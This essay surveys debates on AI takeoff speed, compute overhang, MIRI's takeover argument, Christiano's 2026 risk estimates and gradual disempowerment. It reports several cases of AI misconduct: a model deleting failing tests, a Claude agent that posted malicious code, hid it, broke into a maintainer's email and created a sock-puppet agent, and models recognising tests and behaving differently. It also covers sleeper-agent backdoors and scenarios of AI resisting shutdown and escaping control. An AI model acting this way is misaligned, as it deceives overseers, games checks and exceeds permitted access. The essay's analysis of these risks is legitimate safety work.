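Gradual progress should also make it harder for one project to take control of everything. If several companies have systems nearly as good as the best one, the leader has less of an advantage. The rest of the world would be better defended too. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, imagined an AGI arriving after ordinary people already had AI agents handling their money and protecting them from hackers. Other AI systems would already be working at the frontiers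 of biology and nanotechnology, so the AGI would find fewer easy routes to power. However, more people would have access to powerful AI, including some who would misuse it.

### Altman's preferred quadrant

In OpenAI's 2023 statement, Sam Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination of timeline and takeoff speed was a short timeline with a slow takeoff (the passage is reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement). Short timelines seemed to them "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. They expected a slow takeoff to give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and to adapt.

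For Altman, "slow" partly meant a long time between the first AGI and its more powerful successors. OpenAI still expected the final stages to go quickly, even if the transition started slowly, and thought developers might have to agree to slow down at critical points. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

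Two outside writers reconstructed the reasoning in the same year. They aimed for a version that Altman would recognise as his own, though neither of them fully accepted it. It has four parts:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through short timelines and a slow takeoff safely.

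The reconstruction supports the opening claim with mostly the same mechanisms as above. It adds that continuity would help even if takeoff were fairly quick, because whether each generation of AI can be used to align the next depends mainly on how large the step between them is.

Short timelines are attractive only if waiting would make the takeoff faster. The two writers accepted that, in the abstract, a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better than an early one, since people would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it.

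One reason to think so was that developers could coordinate more easily in 2023 than they might later. Only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the risk. Training also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. With time, more companies might catch up, some of them Chinese and some less cautious. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that OpenAI had made coordination harder by releasing ChatGPT, which shortened timelines and intensified the race. Another replied that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4 to avoid speeding things up. Even if AGI came early enough for companies to coordinate, they would still have to do so.

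### What a year is worth

In the reconstruction, time during takeoff would be especially valuable because safety researchers would have very powerful systems to experiment on, governments would have something concrete to regulate, and people would learn to live with AI by using it. If that is right, it could make sense to give up a longer period before takeoff to gain a shorter one during it.

A participant in the 2023 debate argued that losing one year now to gain half a year later is an even trade if later years are twice as valuable. The same person thought that most current safety work was less than a tenth as valuable as work close to the danger would be, which would make the trade an excellent one.

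Another commenter applied the idea to a pause in AI development, and guessed that a pause would gain six months at the current level of AI but lose three months at a higher level. The pause would then be worthwhile if time at the higher level were worth less than twice as much as time now. If it were worth ten times as much, losing those three months would be equivalent to losing thirty months now.

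However, someone can value later time highly without supporting faster AI progress now. The participant who proposed the exchange also thought that further progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Moving faster certainly brings AGI closer, but it lengthens the takeoff only if the rest of OpenAI's argument is right.

The final claim is that people could get through such a takeoff safely. The two writers said they understood this claim least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is. In the hopeful version, a test reveals that a model is dangerous, and the leading companies agree to slow down before any of them releases a more dangerous one. They use the time to solve alignment with the help of AI assistants too limited to be a threat. Language models might also be unusually easy to align, because they learn a lot about human values from their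 training text.

One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and companies can choose only whether to speed up. The reader then imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, and speeding up lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with speeding up and 3% without it. The higher average depends on the 50% figure, which was a guess about how much damage an overhang would do.

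### The compute overhang argument

Suppose a company always spends $1 billion on its largest training run, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. One unit is the amount of computing that $1 billion buys at the start. The table compares a world where researchers know how to build powerful AI from the beginning with one where they discover the method 20 years later.

| Year | Largest run if researchers have the method from year 0 | Largest run if they find it in year 20 |
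|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | None |
| 5 | 4 units | None |
| 10 | 16 units | None |
| 15 | 64 units | None |
| 20 | 256 units | 256 units |

Both worlds can train the same AI in year 20. In the first world, people have seen eight doublings by then and had years to study the results. In the second, the initial full-sized training run could produce a system 256 times as large as the first world's earliest one. A participant in the chip discussion pointed out that, at the same rate of improvement, $7 trillion worth of computing would cost about $27 billion after 20 years.

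*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* illustrates the argument with a scenario in which language models first appear on the hardware of 2030. Researchers publish the design behind modern language models in 2032 instead of 2017, and by 2035 they have GPT-8. The post argues that AGI in five years, built from familiar language models, may be no worse than AGI in fifteen years, built from something nobody yet recognises, because in both cases most of the useful alignment work would come in the last few years.

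Delay creates a dangerous overhang only if chips improve or pile up while something else holds AI back. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years and woke up to the same chips and the same knowledge, takeoff would be as fast as before. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* applies this to a limit on how much computing power companies may use for training. The limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if AI can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Governments could avoid much of the problem by lifting the limit gradually.

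A restriction at OpenAI gives a small example of how catching up might work. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its newest models, the Astra class, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59% in the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who keep experimenting on permitted models will probably learn things that help them move quickly once a limit ends. However, this was only one week at one company, and the figures don't measure how much the researchers learned.

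### Does early arrival leave less room to grow?

Several readers of Altman's statement were puzzled by the claim that short timelines mean less overhang. In 2023, companies were spending far less on computing than they could, so if AGI arrived soon, they would still be able to scale it up a great deal.

Suppose, in the same example, that researchers find the method in year 0, and its success persuades investors to pay for a $100 billion training run two years later. Because prices have also fallen, that run is about 170 times as large as the first. At a constant budget, the same growth would take more than 18 years. If powerful AI had instead arrived when companies were already spending $100 billion and could raise no more, each doubling in size would have taken two and a half years.

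The disagreement is partly about what happens during the wait. If AI research stops for ten years while chips improve, an overhang builds up. If companies keep working and spending during those ten years, they use up the overhang as it forms. Companies have continued to invest enormous sums since 2023, so the second kind of wait seems more realistic unless governments stop the work. If companies do keep working, the objection is stronger than Altman's argument. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, also reaches the opposite conclusion from Altman's, that takeoff is probably slower if AI research becomes fully automated in 2045 than if this happens much earlier.

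Spending more now might still smooth out the takeoff by leaving less room for spending to jump later. *Are short timelines actually bad?* accepts this reason for moving faster, but only where the speed comes from greater spending. In the model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, however, the largest overhang is in software, meaning how much better AI could become on the chips it already has. A company that spends more on training also has more computers to run copies of the finished AI, and those copies can find the software improvements faster. Extra investment therefore makes takeoff considerably faster if takeoff begins before spending has reached its limit. If spending has already reached its limit, earlier investment doesn't change the top speed.

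Altman's interest in chips made the argument harder to defend. In early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to manufacture more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) pointed out that this would increase the supply of computing power, which Altman had treated as a danger less than a year before. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals during 2025.

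Altman's defenders answered that new chips would go straight into use, so no unused stock would accumulate and developers would see the results as they scaled up. They added that chips specialised for today's models might be unable to run a very different and more dangerous design. A critic replied by analogy that someone who wanted fewer red cars on the road wouldn't build a hundred car factories just because current demand was for blue ones, since the factories could switch colours later.

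The critic's argument is stronger. The overhang argument is a reason to use existing chips now instead of letting them accumulate, but not a reason to make more. Anyone who thinks a chip shortage is keeping takeoff slow should want the shortage to last.

### The case for long timelines and a fast takeoff

One commenter in the 2023 debate tentatively ranked long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination. The commenter's two main worries were that researchers might not solve the technical problem in time and that competition might push companies to deploy unsafe models. Long timelines reduce the technical danger by giving researchers more years. A fast takeoff reduces the competitive danger because rivals have less time to pressure each other while they all hold powerful systems. The commenter agreed that a slow takeoff would allow more trial and error and that short timelines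 would reduce misuse, but gave those benefits less weight.

Another participant answered that a slow takeoff would produce warning shots, which could convince all the major developers that the danger was real and so reduce the pressure to rush. Short timelines would also give Chinese companies less chance to reach the front. The commenter accepted both effects but didn't expect better governance to outweigh the extra competition. The commenter worried more about American companies racing each other, since they seemed at the time to be several years ahead of China.

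Long timelines with a fast takeoff would suit someone who expects theory to solve most of the alignment problem. But if solving it requires experiments on AI close to the dangerous kind, much of the extra time is less useful than it seems, because researchers would spend it studying systems unlike the dangerous ones. A more useful point from the same exchange is that an extra year just before AI becomes dangerous would probably help more than an extra year long before.

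### OpenAI's position in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, only part of the 2023 argument still matched what OpenAI's leaders said, though the company hadn't disowned it. An archived copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* shows that in October 2025 OpenAI added a notice that the details of its corporate structure were out of date, and flagged nothing else.

OpenAI still favored gradual progress in 2025. It said it had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, Altman described the approach to superintelligence as "one smooth curve" that people would experience bit by bit.

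AI progress can be continuous and still be too fast to manage. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as the view of one author, makes this objection. In AI forecasting, "continuous" usually means that progress follows the trend people would have predicted from past data, and that trend can be steep. OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thought the result would probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s. It is hard to see how most governments would adapt to that much change so quickly, even if it came smoothly.

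OpenAI's leaders also stopped sounding confident that takeoff would be slow. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that Altman said in February 2026, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called this stressful. By September, Pachocki strongly expected that AI could keep improving at its recent pace until it reached recursive self-improvement. Those forecasts are closer to short timelines with a fast takeoff than to the quadrant Altman had preferred.

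The reasons for moving quickly had changed as well. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki argued in *Built for broad benefit* that their researchers would need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. In September, Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other dangerous AI. He also wrote that OpenAI could stay at the frontier only by working towards self-improvement, but that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily the right choice for the field as a whole, especially in the short term. Neither piece mentions a compute overhang.

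Slowing down was a secondary point in 2023 but later became central. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow as it approached self-improvement. Altman and Pachocki then proposed an international organisation that could help countries slow frontier development together. By September 2026, Pachocki believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

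In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a Fortune report, Kahn (2026) found it hard to reconcile Pachocki's desire for more powerful AI for defence with his desire for companies to slow down. Pachocki proposed doing both by directing automated research towards alignment and monitoring while limiting how fast companies scale their models. That could work if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up everything else, but OpenAI wrote on the same day that it couldn't assume safety would keep pace.

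## The case that AI takeover stays likely after a gradual rise

A gradual rise gives people more chances to learn from mistakes, but it may still end with AI that nobody can stop. Christiano, the best-known advocate of the gradual view, defined an AI takeover in a November 2026 lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of this within three years.

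### The argument of *The Problem*

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Rob Bensinger with Mitchell Howe and other colleagues, sets out the pessimistic argument in full. It begins with the claim that AI won't stop at human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and connecting more chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power.

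An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep working towards its objective when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish already does this without feelings or desires. Changing an AI's goal or switching it off would also get in its way, so a capable enough AI would tend to prevent people from doing either.

According to MIRI, developers can't reliably choose an AI's objective. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, but doesn't determine why the network produces them. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and they acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them do so until people invented junk food. A superintelligence that acquired the wrong goals in a similar way would have reason to gather resources and to remove anyone who could interfere with it or build a rival. MIRI expects it would succeed. The institute's research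 leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and they want a worldwide halt.

Takeoff speed matters to some of these premises much more than to others.

| Premise | Does it depend on takeoff speed? |
|---|---|
| AI ability doesn't stop at human level | No, though the time AI spends near that level does |
| Superintelligence will pursue goals persistently | No |
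| Current training can't reliably set those goals | No, but a slower rise gives researchers longer to find something better |
| Developers must succeed on the first critical try, with little earlier practice | The single try doesn't; the amount of practice does |
| Wrong goals would give it reason to disempower people | No |
| It would be able to do so | Partly: people might have strong AI defending them |
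| Governments could prevent this by halting development | Partly: they would have more warning, but economies might rely more on AI |

*The Problem* unnecessarily assumes speed in one passage, which states that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outperforms people at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Readers objected to this in the essay's discussion on LessWrong. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from human-level play to far beyond any human, and Go programs took about eight. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage exaggerated.

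One critic thought the correction changed the whole argument. If AI stays near human level for several years, people will have millions of hours of experience with it before superintelligence arrives. They could use that AI for alignment research, study when it misbehaves, and give it the jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. In the same discussion, a participant estimated that three years near human level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

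A contributor to the essay replied that the outcome would probably be the same either way, so a short introduction for the public didn't need to discuss takeoff speeds. That is a reasonable basis for leaving the topic out, but it doesn't answer the critic. Someone can accept every premise marked "no" in the table and still reject the conclusion. A reply to MIRI on the blog Bayesian Investor agrees that there is no ceiling at human level and that wrong goals in a superintelligence would be lethal. It disagrees about how hard alignment is and whether human-level AI leads so directly to superintelligence.

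The critic who listed the advantages of a gradual rise thinks those years would help a great deal, but still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

### A test that nobody can repeat

Gradual progress challenges the "first critical try" premise most directly. MIRI argues that many alignment problems don't appear until an AI is strong enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them without practice on weaker systems. If progress is gradual, they should get at least some practice.

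A defender of *The Problem* argued that this wouldn't remove the critical try, using the example of a city that raises a dragon. While the dragon is small, its keepers can see what goes wrong and correct it. Once it can defeat the army and burn the city, they find out whether their methods still work, and they can't start again if they don't. This is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either, because the keepers still have experience only with dragons too weak to win.

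In the earlier illustration of twenty small steps, each successful test made the next step safer. The dragon argument is that one of those steps is different because an AI's attempt to seize power would fail before it and succeed after it, even though the AI may have become only slightly more capable.

A critic answered that two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. On this view, anyone who claims that safety methods would fail at the critical step has to explain what about that step would break them. Another commenter compared crash tests of cars with tests of satellites. Carmakers sell near-copies of the cars they crashed, so the tests are strong evidence. Satellite engineers can test parts in a vacuum chamber, but those tests are weaker evidence because the chamber doesn't reproduce weightlessness.

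The defender then put numbers on the disagreement. Suppose two dozen things change between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Developers notice early signs of twelve, and think of another six in advance. That leaves six surprises. If developers had a 90% chance of surviving each one, they would survive all six about 53% of the time. If a slower rise revealed four more in advance, leaving two, the figure would be 81%. Gradual progress would then have prevented more than half of the disasters and left a 19% chance of one. (The 90% is invented, and the sum assumes that the surprises are independent and that any failure is fatal.)

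The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from earlier failures. Commenters quoted his older complaint that Yudkowsky blurs these two claims.

The critic's best reply was about the size of the final step. If developers found ways to stop reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by means nobody intended, and those methods kept working as models slowly improved until they could replace AI researchers, the methods would probably also work on a model trained with ten times as much effective computing power. The defender replied that the methods were already failing. Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code couldn't pass, and no company had stopped to fix the problem before building something stronger. That is a serious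 objection to how companies behave, but the critic was describing what careful developers could do if progress were gradual. The final test can't be repeated in either case, but developers' chance of failing it depends heavily on what they do with the earlier ones.

### Good behaviour that proves little

Extrapolating from weaker systems is least reliable if they behave well only because someone is watching. MIRI points out that lying low until there is a chance to seize power is an obvious strategy that people of ordinary intelligence can manage. Training might even encourage it, because if developers penalise every deception they catch, a network can score better by becoming either honest or harder to catch. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned at the lectures where Christiano spoke that a system can produce answers people like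 without pursuing the goals they intended.

MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid them during evaluations and reasoned, though badly, about when to lie to the evaluators. The experiment shows that a hidden flaw can survive testing, but because the researchers planted the behaviour, it provides little evidence about how often such flaws arise by themselves.

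An incident from 2026 is more worrying in that respect. According to Field, Christiano described an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

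Better test results can therefore come from safer AI or from AI that recognises tests. Suppose 20 out of 100 trained models are deceptive. In the first year, a test catches 18 of them, and developers discard those. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are deceptive, or about 2%. In the second year, 20 of 100 new models are again deceptive, but they recognise the test, so it catches only 4. Of the 96 models that pass, 16 are deceptive, or about 17%. Fewer models fail the test in the second year, but a model that passes is about seven times as likely to be deceptive.

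People who favour a gradual rise can reply that they expected incidents like the one on GitHub. The deception was elaborate, but people discovered it, and the agent was nowhere near able to take over. One participant in the LessWrong discussion saw no reason why scheming (deceiving developers as part of a plan to gain power) should be as hard as taking over the world. If it is much easier, developers should encounter many failed schemers before a successful one, and can learn what prevents scheming. Another participant gave about a 60% chance that AI wouldn't scheme in the vast majority of situations until somewhat after it had surpassed the top human experts at nearly everything.

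That reply is strong if developers catch the early schemers and understand why they schemed, but much weaker if they only retrain each model until the visible misbehaviour stops. That would leave them in the same position as in the second year of the example.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep. He had in mind Davidson's 2023 forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Christiano's lectures included a scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months.

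At that speed, models may change a lot between safety tests even if each is only slightly better than the last. A company that produces a slightly better model every week for six months will produce 26 models. If a proper safety evaluation takes a month, the company can finish only six, and each will cover a model four or five versions beyond the last one tested. The company could use AI to evaluate faster, but then it has to know that it can trust that AI.

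Even a deliberate slowdown could be very fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan meant to spread power widely and keep the transition reversible, which Kokotajlo discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. Under that plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The best answer to the Everest comparison is that a skier on a smooth slope can see it and may be able to brake. A company that sees its models improving rapidly can wait for the evaluations to finish before training the next one, which it could not do in a sudden jump. But this advantage depends on people being able and willing to stop. Christiano doubts that they are, and told his audience that "our brakes are not good enough".

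### AI labour for safety and for everything else

In the earlier worked example, when AI sped up safety researchers as much as everyone else, they finished the same amount of work on both paths. They did 10% of it in the last year before superintelligence on the sudden path and 27% on the gradual path. This late work would probably be the most relevant, because it would use the most advanced systems, but developers would have only months to check it and put it into practice.

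Safety research may also be harder to hand over to AI than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can often measure progress with a benchmark, but people trying to align a superintelligence need to know whether a method that works now will keep working on a system nobody has built. MIRI argues that training on human ratings stops working once people can't understand what the AI proposes, and that using unaligned AI to align superintelligence is unsound for similar reasons.

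Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less pessimistic. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, he said he thought the companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody had compelling evidence they would still work when AI went from human-level to superhuman. The mathematician Olle Häggström was blunter, writing in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is hoping that more capable AI will solve the problem for them.

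A LessWrong commenter described how that could go well. AI would not start scheming until after it had overtaken the best human experts, and people would then have a decent amount of time to get good alignment research out of it and hand over the work. The commenter gave the first condition a 60% chance and both together about 35%, which implies a chance of nearly 60% for the second if the first holds. The commenter thought things could also go well in other ways that needed more human effort, and put the overall odds closer to a coin toss than to doom by default.

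A company with a hundred million AI researchers could also assign most of them to safety. This option is perhaps the most attractive feature of a gradual rise, and the only technical luck it requires is AI that does honest work. But the researchers working on safety wouldn't be helping the company keep up with its rivals.

### How a small lead could become decisive

In a 2019 post called *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo argued that one group could gain a large enough lead to dominate the world even after a gradual rise. He was disputing the expectation that a gradual rise would leave several projects too close together for any one to overpower the rest. When technology advances faster, he argued, the same lead in calendar time amounts to a larger lead in technology.

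If rivals always need a year to copy the leading project's work, the leader is ahead by one year's progress at the ordinary human pace of research. If AI makes research ten times as fast and copying still takes a year, the same one-year lead amounts to ten years' progress at the human pace. MIRI describes a far more extreme case, in which superintelligence is like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. Each could do about two centuries of thinking in a week, though MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow them down.

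If the leading project hasn't solved alignment, its AI, rather than its owners, might get the advantage. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies could each run a million copies of one to three top systems. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, and nobody would have chosen their values, because nobody yet knows how. Having several companies would help only if their systems kept one another in check, but systems with similar designs and training might well share flaws.

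The best reply is that copying can speed up too. If AI makes research ten times as fast but also cuts the time rivals need to copy the leader from a year to about five weeks, the leader is again ahead by about one year of progress at the old pace. Rivals can also hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its methods. Stealing currently seems easy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

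Leaks make it less likely that one company will dominate. They also spread dangerous techniques to more groups and discourage a careful company from stopping, because someone else may continue with its work. So the decisive-advantage argument is weakest when security is poor, but then the least cautious project determines how safe everyone is.

### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano has accepted much of the case for gradual progress for longer than almost anyone, so his current estimates are a useful test of how reassuring that case is. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He spoke as a private citizen in the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November. The table combines figures from that interview and the lectures with one that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Board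 Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*.

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1 year | Development doesn't slow | Maybe 1 in 3 |
| AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
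| Death, enslavement or other severe disruption from misaligned AI | 1 year | None stated | Maybe 20% |

The 20% covers collateral damage that prevents people from living normally, which could happen without a successful takeover, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 10%. The 10% is also rough, since Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude.

He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 33% if progress continues at full speed, and the chance of takeover in that time at well above 10%. If AI would need to be superintelligent to take over that soon, these estimates imply that the chance of takeover given superintelligence is well above 30%. That is much lower than MIRI's 90%, which is for extinction, a worse outcome than takeover. But it is still too high to suggest that he thinks gradual progress makes people safe.

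Christiano's reasoning begins with recursive self-improvement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast was several months to several years.

Christiano also thinks the resulting systems may have reason to resist control. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and so teaches them to get as much reward as possible. Researchers have long suspected that this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. In his statement, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown this possibility was no longer only theoretical. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better grading and fixes for reward hacking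 should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

In Häggström's summary of the takeover Christiano describes, a large group of AI agents would gain effective control of the company that built them and copy themselves out of it. Billions of copies would then control the internet's infrastructure and eventually overthrow the US government. In the lectures, Christiano added that such AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the crisis or the government was abusing its power.

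Some gradualists expect AI to need years of real-world practice before it could do anything like this. Christiano disagrees, and argued to Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with.

His advice is to pause some work on algorithms until companies improve their security.

### What has changed since 2018

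The dates have changed most. In 2023, in an earlier interview that Patel also titled *Paul Christiano*, his forecast for very powerful AI was 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Three years later, he thought there was about twice that 2030 probability of superintelligence within a single year if development didn't slow. (The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same level of AI.)

The surge of AI results in mathematics in October 2026 was part of the reason. According to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026), Christiano argued that a single month had surpassed the previous decade of advances, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

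Christiano's general picture has changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, it is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano told AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they would eventually be unable to reverse the decision. He still expects AI to improve by speeding up its own development, and still thinks people can learn from weaker systems, but he no longer seems to expect a comfortable amount of time to do so. He told Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

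His one-in-three scenario could count as a fast takeoff under his own 2018 test. World output has grown far too slowly to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled during the following year, no complete four-year doubling would have come first. The takeoff would count as slow only if factories, regulation or something else held back the economy for several years after superintelligence arrived. Yet in the same scenario, slightly weaker AI would already have transformed mathematics and sped up AI research, much as Christiano predicted.

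## The case that gradual change creates its own route to disaster

People could also lose control of the future without any AI trying to seize it. Institutions would hand more of their work to AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, until people had little influence over those institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved only in small steps. A slow takeoff would give institutions time to reorganise around AI. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, most of them would still rely on human labour when superintelligence arrived.

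*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a disempowered humanity that remains numerous and prosperous but has no meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and no realistic way of regaining it. That last condition is essential to the definition. People delegate decisions to doctors, fund managers and governments all the time, and this doesn't disempower them as long as they can change the instructions or dismiss whoever they appointed.

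### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions depend on their work. A company or an army has to stop if enough of its staff or soldiers refuse to work. AI that can do the work removes this source of influence, and may weaken voting and consumer choice as well.

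Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, wages become a smaller share of income, and more production goes to what AI firms and governments buy, such as chips, power stations and weapons.

Culture has depended on human labour too. A society whose beliefs left its members unable to work or feed themselves would decline, and others would overtake it. If AI did the work, such a society could stay rich, so ideas that harm people could spread much further than before.

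Today, one institution can often make up for another's failures, as when voters force a government to regulate a company. But a company made rich by AI could pay for content that changes what voters want, and a government that depended on the company would have less reason to resist it.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions how well institutions serve people now. If they already ignore people much of the time, the feedback meant to correct them is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. That is a fair criticism of their starting point, but their argument depends mainly on institutions treating people worse once they no longer need them.

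### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Imagine a country that collects $1 trillion a year, nine-tenths of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. Over 15 years, AI firms take over most of the work and pay most of the tax.

| Year | Tax from workers | Tax from AI firms | Revenue lost if all workers strike for a month | Revenue lost if the AI firms leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 billion | $100 billion | 7.5% | 10% |
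| 5 | $700 billion | $500 billion | 4.9% | 42% |
| 10 | $400 billion | $1,400 billion | 1.9% | 78% |
| 15 | $100 billion | $3,900 billion | 0.2% | 98% |

In year 0, the government has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work, whatever ministers think of them. By year 15, a new school adds almost nothing to revenue, while a new power station for data centres adds a lot. With four times as much money, the government could treat people very generously, but it no longer has to. Ministers can ignore a strike but not an AI firm's threat to move abroad. If AI has also replaced police officers and civil servants, they can no longer refuse to carry out an unjust order.

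Elections could continue throughout. Nobody would need to plan the result, because each year ministers would only have to approve projects that brought in more money than they cost.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that language models process, makes the same comparison. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their rulers, so the comparison is better evidence for a loss of political influence than for mass poverty. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income,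 although Norway still needs its workers.

The token tax proposal calls for governments to act early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. But a government that relied on token taxes for its revenue would depend on AI firms much as the imaginary government does. The tax would protect people better if they had a legal right to the money.

### When AI pursues what people can measure

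Christiano described a related process in the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Trial and error already favours goals that are easy to measure, and Christiano expected machine learning to increase that advantage by searching through far more strategies than people could.

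One of his examples is law enforcement. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce the number of crimes people report. At first the AI plans better patrols, and both crime and reports fall. Once the easy improvements have been made, the simplest way to reduce reports further is to make reporting difficult. Officials notice and start measuring how safe people feel instead. The AI then finds messages that make people feel safe.

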